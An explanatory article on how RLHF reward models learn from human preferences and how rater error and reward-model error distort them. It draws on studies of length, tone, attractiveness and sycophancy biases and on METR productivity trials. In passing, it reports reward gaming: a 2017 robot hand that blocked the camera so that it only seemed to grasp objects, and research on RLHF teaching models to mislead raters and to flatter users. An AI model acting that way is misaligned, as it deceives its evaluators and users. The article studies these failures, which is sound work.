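# How learned reward signals relate to true and perceived quality in AI training

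## How does a reward signal learn what counts as good?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models using people's judgements of the models' outputs. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number as a reward, and changes so as to receive higher numbers. In chess or an arcade game, the rules determine the reward. No comparable rule exists for a helpful answer or a fair summary, so developers collect people's judgements, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. RLHF became prominent with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022, and developers still use it as one part of training chat assistants.

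The reward model learns from a record of which outputs people preferred. People sometimes prefer a bad output because its fault is hard to see, and the model sometimes predicts their preferences badly. Both failures make the reward a less accurate measure of quality, but they need different remedies.

### From comparisons to a score

The modern form of the method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the usual reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. After about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot could do backflips. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip, according to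 OpenAI's post on the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

Developers of language models adopted the scheme with few changes. They start from a model pretrained on large amounts of text and fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote. The result is the starting policy, where "policy" means the model under training, seen as a rule for producing outputs. They then sample two outputs for the same prompt, and a rater, who may be a paid contractor or an ordinary user, records which one is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the field, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Somebody asked who the South African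 president is. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa, in a longer reply that advised checking a recent source. The rater's choice between two such answers goes into the training data, usually without a record of whether the facts, the caution or the length decided it.

The reward model turns these choices into numbers. It is typically a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single score for a prompt and an output together. To connect scores with choices they mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

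P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves every prediction the same. A score of 7 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other outputs for the same prompt.

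Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair of outputs, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). It is small when the chosen output scores well above the rejected one and grows when the rejected one scores higher. This trains the model to predict which output was chosen, and the calculation includes no measure of quality.

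### Training against the score

Once the reward model exists, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For InstructGPT, according to Lambert, in *Training Overview*, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 example answers for the first fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this last step. The reward model has seen only certain kinds of output, so developers subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. The policy is trying to maximise

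average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL divergence, the second term, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If it is zero, the two policies produce every output with the same probability. Suppose the starting policy answers a question in two ways, each half the time, and after training it gives the first answer 90% of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Lambert, in *Regularization*, notes that the divergence becomes large when the new policy often produces outputs that the old one almost never did, and that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026. The number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. If β is too low, the policy tends to find bad outputs that score well. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, traces this over-optimisation to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure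 stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give. The best policy under it produces each output with a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(score/β)

so that a lead of 1 in score multiplies an output's odds by about 2.7 if β is 1, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1. Real training only approximates this, but the formula is a good guide to what a given penalty permits.

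A reward model can also improve outputs without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n outputs from the policy, scores each with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n widens the search for whatever the reward model scores highly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution to express an output's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the output's current probability and its probability at the start of training, plus a constant that cancels when comparing two outputs to the same prompt. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can use to train the policy directly. This is simpler, but it relies on the same formula and the same recorded choices, so any fault in those choices passes directly into the policy.

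Current training also uses signals other than human preference. Developers often ask a language model to judge two outputs in place of a human rater, and for mathematics and code they can use automatic checks, such as answer keys or tests that a program must pass. The recipes that Lambert describes mix these sources. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe, used about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with automatic checks. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 mostly used checkable reasoning problems, with reward models fitted to preferences added in the last stage. Some 2026 recipes train around ten specialist models and distil them into one. There is still no automatic check to replace human preference for tone, helpfulness, or anything else without an answer key.

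### Three quantities and two errors

True quality is how good an output is by the standard that matters, such as correctness or the user's eventual benefit, whether or not anyone notices. Perceived quality is how good the output seems to the person judging it, given their time and information. The reward model's score is a prediction of perceived quality.

An experiment can measure true quality, perceived quality and the learned reward separately. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did this with questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had already decided which answers were correct. The raters in the study had three minutes per question, and the training score came from a separate model fitted to human judgements. A rater with three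 minutes and a long passage might approve an answer that a careful reader would reject.

Rater error is the difference between the raters' judgement and true quality. Reward-model error is the difference between the reward model's score and the judgement raters would give. Because only gaps between scores carry meaning, both errors really concern comparisons. For two outputs to the same prompt, and with everything on one scale:

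score gap − true gap = (score gap − perceived gap) + (perceived gap − true gap)

The first bracketed term is reward-model error and the second is rater error. The two errors can add up or cancel. If raters overrate long answers and a crude reward model fails to learn that bias, its scores are closer to true quality than the raters' scores are.

Terms differ between authors. Liu and colleagues use "reward-model error" for the whole difference between the learned score and true utility, which is sensible for studying what an optimiser will exploit. But this combines the gap between the learned score and perceived quality with the gap between perceived quality and true utility. A developer who checks how often the reward model correctly predicts held-out comparisons measures only the first gap. A reward model could pass that test perfectly and still rank outputs in the wrong order by true utility.

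### Sixty raters out of a hundred

Suppose a hundred raters compare two answers to a question that has one correct answer. Answer A is correct but plain, and answer B is wrong but polished. Sixty of the raters prefer B. Suppose also that a larger group of similar people would split the same way.

Write d for B's lead over A in score. The average loss over the hundred comparisons is

−0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d)

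and it is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, which means d = ln(60/40), about 0.41. A perfectly fitted reward model therefore scores the wrong answer higher by 0.41. Suppose a reward model had somehow detected the mistake in B and gave A the same lead instead. Its average loss would be 0.75, against 0.67 for the model that matches the vote, and further training would push it towards B. Reward-model error is zero here, and rater error accounts for the whole of the wrong ranking.

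More ratings of the same kind do not help, because they only estimate the same lead for B, 0.41, more precisely. Going from a hundred votes to ten thousand reduces the uncertainty in the 60% from about ten percentage points either way to about one.

Allowing for human error in the formula moves the score further in the wrong direction. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people slip even on easy comparisons. Under that assumption, ten of the hundred votes are random, five for each side, and the remaining 55 to 35 split gives B a lead of ln(55/35), about 0.45. The correction deals with careless mistakes, which fall on both sides equally, but the sixty raters here were misled by the same polish.

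A more elaborate version, which Liu and colleagues review, gives each rater a separate reliability and multiplies the score gap by it. This addresses the problem more directly, but as long as every reliability is above zero, the formula implies that the higher-scoring output wins more than half the votes on average. It therefore rules out a stable majority for the worse answer. The fit can favour A only if other comparisons indicate that the forty raters who chose A are more reliable than the sixty who chose B, which is a different kind of evidence from another hundred votes on A and B.

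Training a policy on the reward can amplify the majority's preference even when the reward model predicts the raters' votes accurately. Suppose the starting policy produces A and B equally often. With β at 1, the exact solution gives B 60% of the time, which matches the vote. With β at 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the policy gives the wrong answer, B, 98% of the time. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so the small size of B's lead does not protect the correct answer. With n at 4, it returns A only if all four draws are A, which happens one time in sixteen. DPO with the same votes and β has the same target policy as the penalised training.

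Changing the raters' judgements would help. Raters with more time, a reference text or knowledge of the subject might prefer A by 70 to 30 on the same pair, and the same fitting procedure would then score A higher by ln(70/30), about 0.85.

### An early case: the robot hand

The best-known early example is a simulated robot from the 2017 project. OpenAI's post describes how the robot was supposed to grasp items but instead learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The human evaluators saw the scene through that camera. Their approval was reasonable given what they could see, and a reward model that predicted this approval made a correct prediction.

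The post doesn't report separately how well the reward model fitted the evaluators' judgements, so some of the error may have come from there too. But the fix suggests that most of the trouble lay in what the evaluators could see. The team added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easy to estimate, and OpenAI reports that this addressed the problem. OpenAI concluded in 2017 that the method can do no better than the evaluator's sense of which behaviours "look correct".

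The paper from the same project also describes a failure that did not come from rater error. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it. They replaced human raters with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher reward in the underlying game, so the comparisons contained no errors. On Pong, the table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had captured only part of the reward behind the comparisons, and the agent's behaviour had moved away from the early clips used to fit the model. Collecting new comparisons during training fixed this problem. It would not have fixed the robot hand if the camera angle had stayed the same, because the evaluators could have kept approving the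 same trick.

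## How well do human ratings track true quality?

The hundred raters who split 60 to 40 in favor of a polished wrong answer were hypothetical, but researchers can measure how often real raters make that mistake before anyone trains a model on the ratings. People are good at judging faults they can see at a glance, such as a refusal to answer. They are much worse at spotting factual errors, and worse still when the answer sounds confident.

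### Noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose each rater's score is the output's true quality, plus a bias b that all the raters share, plus noise that differs from rater to rater and has standard deviation s. The average of n ratings then has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n

On a five-point scale with b = 0.5 and s = 1, a single rating is typically off by about 1.1 points, the average of 25 ratings by about 0.54, and the average of 2,500 by 0.50. After the first few dozen ratings, adding raters barely reduces the error.

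Adding raters can make a majority vote on a yes-or-no question less accurate. If each rater independently spots a factual error 30% of the time, a majority of five spots it 16% of the time and a majority of a hundred almost never does. If each spots it 70% of the time, a majority of five spots it 84% of the time.

Whether an error counts as noise or bias depends on what is being compared. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* noted that voters in a new type of comparison favoured the answer on the left. If every model appears on the left half the time, this habit helps each model as often as it hurts, so it averages out like noise. But a preference for long answers helps the wordier model in every vote, which biases the comparison. In September 2025, the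 site began discarding votes from users whose voting patterns looked arbitrary. This removes noise, but it keeps votes from conscientious users who are swayed by formatting.

Machine translation researchers ran into problems with human ratings years ago. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on what language-model research can learn from that field, warns that asking people for preferences without clear guidance produces data that are both noisy and systematically wrong. It adds that people's pairwise rankings of translations often failed to produce a consistent order.

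### What raters agree on

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to judge 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. A different group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

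The researchers collected extra annotations for 200 pairs of texts to measure how far raters agreed. They used Gwet's AC1, on which 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement was 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to see, and 0.64 for factual errors, which take work to check and had the lowest agreement of the error types.

Hosking and colleagues planted outputs that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked the planted outputs as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither fault depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters formed a first impression and let it influence their other judgements. If so, raters may agree simply because they share that impression, which would make their agreement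 weak evidence of accuracy.

The team also fitted a regression to see which errors the overall scores depended on. Refusals lowered the scores most. Factual errors lowered them much less, and so did inconsistencies, where the output misrepresented the request. The researchers conclude that a single preference score under-represents factuality. The regression may exaggerate this, because raters agreed least about factual errors and noise in a predictor shrinks its weight. A user could also reasonably prefer an answer with one wrong detail to no answer.

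### Confident answers hide their errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Two more instructions varied how complex the language was. Including answers written without any of these instructions, there were 1,500 outputs. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The rates below leave out refusals.

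| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by crowd | Factual errors found by researchers | Inconsistencies found by crowd | Inconsistencies found by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the tone of the answers grew more confident, crowd raters reported fewer factual errors while the researchers reported more. A developer relying on the crowd's ratings would rank the three styles for accuracy in exactly the wrong order. The crowd reported a little over half as many factual errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but only about a tenth as many in assertive ones.

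Three hundred outputs over five conditions makes about 60 per condition, and at that size the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The growth in the crowd's shortfall, from about 5 percentage points to about 22, is less likely to be chance, since by a rough calculation it is a little over two standard errors. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their own judgments are not strictly unbiased. The instructions changed the content as well as the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The models date from 2023, so the percentages themselves should not be applied to current systems, whose errors are probably rarer and harder to find.

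### Experts, checking time and separate questions

The experts and non-experts compared in the table differed in more than knowledge. Crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of outputs, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical crowdworker spent less than three minutes on two outputs and a list of possible errors. The researchers were not paid per pair and cared about the result. Any of these differences could explain the gap. To separate them, an experiment would need to have experts and non-experts judge the same outputs under both a short and a long time limit.

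Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance* (2025), built a set of deliberately flawed answers and had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then tried having each aspect of an answer scored separately instead of asking for one verdict. This markedly improved the language models' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to the crowdworkers'. One likely reason is that a separate question about accuracy only helps a rater who has found the mistake.

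Overall scores also depend on what raters do beforehand. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had just checked for errors and from people who had not, and the checkers' scores followed the errors more closely. Asking raters to check first is easy and makes them give more weight to the errors they find, but it does not correct for the errors they miss.

Non-experts can miss improvements too. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment in a machine learning course with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. For about half of the submissions, chosen at random, the teaching assistants saw an AI-written draft of feedback that they could edit, send or ignore. Students rated the feedback on these submissions about as useful as the feedback on the others (a difference of −0.01, with a standard error of 0.06), but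 expert evaluators generally preferred it because it was more specific. Neither judgement shows which feedback taught the students more.

### Length, formatting and tone in public votes

Public leaderboards offer far more votes than any laboratory study, though usually without a check on whether the winning answer was right. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group that ran Chatbot Arena tried to separate style from substance. It took the Bradley-Terry formula, in which each model has a strength, and added terms for style:

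P(A beats B) = σ(strength_A − strength_B + γ × style difference)

For length, the style difference is (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B), rescaled so that different features are comparable. Dividing by the total makes the difference between 500 and 520 tokens small and the difference between 20 and 40 large. The fit estimates γ and the strengths together, so if a model wins partly by writing more, the fit attributes some of its wins to length.

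Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, one extra unit of length on the rescaled measure raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while one extra unit of lists raises it to about 51%. These effects are modest in a single vote, but leading models have similar strengths, so the ranking changed a good deal. The top model kept its place, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

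Votes on 2025 models show the same pattern. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers votes that Scale AI, which sells training data, collected in its own chat application on models including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, even after the adjustment for length and formatting. Scale AI guesses that people take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that some unmeasured factor could be responsible.

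Tone also affects ratings. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone to the Chatbot Arena adjustment, using a language model to classify the tone of each reply. In Arena's published win rates, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Flattery is a related but separate worry, since a reply can be cheerful without being flattering.

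None of these figures shows that the longer or warmer answer was worse. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing this because it compares automatic judges with both Arena votes and verified correct answers. One of the judges, NaiveVerbosityModel, appears from its name to just pick the longer answer. On hard prompts it matched the voters 59.8% of the time, while the best judge in the comparison matched them only 68.6% of the time. On questions with checkable answers it chose the correct response 46% of the time on average, slightly worse than chance, and on one set of programming problems only 31% of the time.

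Length predicted votes but not correctness, though the two tests used different material. Voters compared 20 leading models, while the correctness test used many answers to each question from four smaller models. Better models might write longer answers even if a given model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. In 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for the factual accuracy of answers as well as people's votes.

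### When style is part of quality

Raters are not mistaken to prefer a style that helps the reader. A worked solution to a problem is longer than a bare answer and often better, and LMSYS itself notes that step-by-step reasoning could increase both length and quality. In such cases, adjusting for length removes credit the model earned. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar adjustment to an automatic judge, which it describes as estimating what the preference would be if both outputs had the same length. This makes sense when the extra length is padding but works poorly when an explanation needs the space.

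The right style also depends on the request. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time on Arena, which thinks this is probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, so in August 2025 Arena stopped adjusting its search leaderboard for style by default. Style can also be a clue to accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 25.0% of answers written in simple language and 18.6% of those written in complex language. A rater who trusted the more complex answer would have done slightly better than chance at choosing the accurate one, but with only about 60 answers in each group, the difference may be luck.

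Some evidence suggests that voters also respond to substance. Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers. The thinking versions won more often on difficult prompts but had little or no advantage on easy ones. If voters simply preferred slow or elaborate answers, the thinking versions should have had an advantage on both.

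To separate helpful style from misleading style, a study has to measure what the style does to the rating and what it does to true quality, and compare the two:

change in rater error = (rating of styled version − rating of plain version) − (true quality of styled version − true quality of plain version)

That requires versions with the same content, shown to raters at random, and a measure of quality independent of those raters. For factual questions, the measure can be an answer key, or experts who check the claims without knowing which version the researchers expect to do worse. Regressions on votes estimate only the first bracket, and imperfectly, because nobody randomised the length. Hosking and colleagues estimated both brackets but let the content vary. An answer key is not enough to judge a style meant to help people understand. Researchers also have to test whether readers understood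 more or did the job better.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial that followed users through to an outcome (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The finished work usually went through the project's normal review.

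The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Their recorded times were actually 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts also wrongly predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The programmers were judging a tool's benefit rather than comparing two answers, but AI developers collect this kind of judgement when they ask users whether an assistant helped. These programmers were experienced, knew the work thoroughly and had just done it. They also reported their own times for each task, though they typically recorded their screens too. They misjudged the overall difference AI had made, which they could estimate only by imagining how long the same work would have taken without it.

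The slowdown does not generalise well, and Becker and colleagues attribute much of it to the setting they studied. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 96 Google engineers on one complex task. It estimates that AI saved about 21% of the time, with a wide margin of error, so a programmer there who reported a 20% saving would have been about right.

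METR repeated its experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers returning from the first study (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). METR regards these numbers as unreliable and thinks the true time saving is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

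After its follow-up, METR thinks it likely that AI speeds these developers up more than it did in early 2025, so the original slowdown is a poor guide to 2026. The follow-up does not show that the developers were right in 2025, and it does not include a new comparison of believed and measured time savings. The developers' beliefs about AI now also affect which tasks the experiment can measure. The experiment cannot show whether those beliefs are accurate, in which case the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most, or inflated, in which case the bias is smaller than it looks.

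Surveys avoid that problem but bring back the earlier one. In a survey of 349 technical workers, published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work produced. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR had expected this gap because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do but not worth much. For example, a dashboard that AI builds in an hour might have taken a week by hand, but the project might hardly need it.

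The same respondents estimated their gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times. The first trial measured a slowdown at around that time, although its participants were different people doing different work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and may have corrected or overcorrected for the trial's findings. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

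## What does a reward model learn from those ratings?

A reward model learns to use any feature of an output that helps predict the raters' choices. These features include quality, but also length, confidence and agreement with the user. If raters like long answers, a model that predicts their choices well has to reward length. But a model can also learn to reward length when raters don't care about it, because length correlates with something they do care about.

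### A regression with two clues

Suppose raters score answers purely on their quality, q, and make no mistakes. The reward model has no direct access to q, only two clues. One is a reading of the content, m, which equals q plus a random error. The other is the answer's length, ℓ, which also equals q plus a random error, because the better answers in this dataset tend to be longer. (The scale for length is chosen so that an answer one unit better is on average one unit longer.) Let q have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let each error be independent and have a variance of 1 too. The linear formula that best predicts the raters' scores is then

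predicted score = m/3 + ℓ/3

The formula gives length as much weight as content, although the raters gave length none. The fitting worked correctly. On these answers, the formula has an average squared error of 0.33, while the best formula that ignores length, m/2, has an error of 0.50, so training pushes the model towards using length.

The formula becomes less accurate when length no longer goes with quality, for instance because the policy has started to pad its answers. Two units of padding add 2/3 to the score, while a real improvement of one unit, with no change in length, adds only 1/3 on average. On new answers whose length varies as much as before but is unrelated to quality, the formula's error rises to 0.78, while the error of m/2 stays at 0.50. More ratings of the original kind would leave both weights at 1/3. A more accurate reading of the content would reduce the weight on length,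 to 1/6 if the error in m had a quarter of the variance.

If the raters also like length for its own sake and score each answer q + 0.2ℓ, the weight on length becomes 0.33 + 0.2 = 0.53. The 0.2 is rater error, which the model has copied correctly. The 0.33 becomes reward-model error once length no longer predicts quality. Collecting ratings on answers whose length and quality vary independently would remove the 0.33 but not the 0.2.

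Real reward models don't receive length as a separate input, but a large language model can easily detect it from the text, so the same reasoning applies.

### Length, hedging and agreement

The two best-known biases were documented in 2023. Singhal and colleagues described length bias in RLHF, and Sharma and colleagues found that preference models often scored answers that agreed with the user above correct ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) checked whether such biases persist, testing four recent reward models, including the leader on a major benchmark, and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

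To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school maths questions, because an answer can get longer without becoming wrong. Each question came with an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded correct one (477 words). Padding should not affect how often a reward model scores the correct answer above the incorrect one. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on answers of normal length but did well when the correct answer was padded, so it was mostly responding to length. Several of the newer models were instead more likely to score the incorrect answer higher when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overshoot.

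A correlation between length and score does not establish a bias either. One of the models that gave padded maths answers lower scores still tended to score longer answers higher on a broad benchmark (rank correlation 0.27). *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that part of this relationship is genuine, since longer answers often contain more information. It cites evidence that the relationship flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens.

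To test hedging, Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of an answer. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged one, although the hedged one is less likely to mislead a user. Hosking and colleagues found a similar pattern in crowdworkers, who reported fewer errors in more assertive answers. The reward models may have learned this preference from raters like these, or they may have picked it up the way the regression picked up length. Fein and colleagues compared the scores with an answer key rather than with raters' judgements, so their results don't separate these two sources of error.

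One test of agreement with the user added a user's suggestion to questions that a reward model had gotten right without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the best model chose it 24% of the time and the worst 63%. One of the strong recent models chose it 58% of the time. When the suggestion was right, the recent models chose it between 84% and almost 100% of the time, but the DeBERTa model chose it only 60% of the time, even though it had picked the same answers without the suggestion. Some of that model's failures must therefore come from instability rather than a tendency to agree with the user.

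*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested public reward models on full replies instead of short answers. For each prompt containing a misconception, it sampled 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On a significant share of prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score.

The preference for agreement can appear even without human raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores outputs by adding up weighted items from a rubric. The weights were fitted to preferences that Gemma, an open language model, expressed while following Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Sycophantic replies may have had other qualities that Gemma favoured, such as warmth, in which case the regression example applies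 here too.

LMSYS found that formatting affects public votes, so it can also affect the scores of a reward model trained on such ratings. Fein and colleagues tested whether scores depend on how closely a text resembles the writing of a particular language model. The correlations averaged about 0.1, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how outputs rank. They interpreted this as contamination by style, though some of it could arise because certain language models write better answers.

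### One bias from raters to finished images

A single bias is easier to follow from start to finish in images. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces described to them as AI-generated, though half were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked the images by fidelity or quality, others by aesthetic preference. The participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

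The main analysis compares only the two real photographs in each set. Because both are real and of similar technical quality, someone judging fidelity has little reason to prefer one. Participants still tended to rank the more attractive face higher under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetics), though the tendency was weaker when the instruction mentioned fidelity (p = 0.028). Someone asked about aesthetic preference may legitimately choose the more attractive face, but someone asked about fidelity who does so is making a rating error. One weakness is that people rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so a high ranking may have raised the rating.

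Mannering and colleagues then replayed these choices as a simulated leaderboard with Elo ratings. When the AI faces were much more attractive than the real ones (68 against 34 on average), they finished 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were somewhat more attractive (64 against 54), they led by only 12 points. The researchers chose these match-ups to show that a leaderboard could be vulnerable and do not claim to have measured the distortion in an existing one.

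The team then tested five reward models trained on people's choices between images. They used software to edit 100 photographs along 40 attributes, such as blond hair or an oval face, and had the models score the resulting 16,000 images. For four of the models, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute, at 0.49 to 0.68. For the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30, possibly because its raters' instructions stressed fidelity and a match with the prompt. Two scoring models not trained on human preferences did not favour attractiveness in this way, although many of the preference models began as versions of one of them.

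This suggests that the bias comes from the preference data, but the evidence is indirect because the reward models had learned from other people's ratings, not those of the 47 participants. The editing software may also have changed more than attractiveness. Unedited photographs avoid that problem. On two sets of them, scores from HPSv3, the only one of the five models trained partly on real images, still correlated with attractiveness at 0.35.

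Finally, the team used one of the reward models, HPSv2.1, to steer image generators given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate classifier rated the attractiveness of the resulting faces from 0 to 1. Faces from one generator, PixArt-α, averaged 0.15 before steering and 0.87 after 20 steps. The reward score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 even though the faces no longer matched the prompt. In a related run of 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, and nearly all the faces whose apparent age changed looked younger.

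### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is a weak guide

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy in predicting held-out comparisons, which counts mistakes without regard to what kind they are.

Suppose 5% of a policy's outputs are confident nonsense. Reward model X misranks 10% of pairs, but only when the two outputs are nearly equal in quality. Reward model Y ranks everything correctly except that it puts the nonsense at the top. A random pair contains exactly one nonsense output 9.5% of the time, so Y's accuracy is about 90%, about the same as X's. Best-of-64 sampling with X still returns something close to the best answer. With Y, it returns nonsense whenever at least one of the 64 draws is nonsense, which happens 96% of the time.

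Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the result of training. People's true preferences were not available, so they used reward models as the standard. They trained ten from the same language model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each of the ten then served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. For every pairing they calculated

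(gold reward after optimising the proxy − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward after optimising the gold reward − gold reward at the start)

which is the share of the possible gain that the proxy delivered. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Wen, Lou and colleagues call the relationship weak. That seems harsh for 0.75, but reward models with similar accuracy did produce policies of quite different quality. On maths prompts alone, the correlation under PPO was only about 0.15.

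Real reward models may be harder to predict than these. Flipping labels at random adds noise, but public reward models also differ in their biases. The example of X and Y suggests that accuracy is worst at detecting biases.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmark pairs can differ from the outputs a policy produces during training, which could make the measured accuracy misleading. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that taking test outputs from the model they were optimising did not consistently improve the prediction, but testing with more outputs per prompt did.

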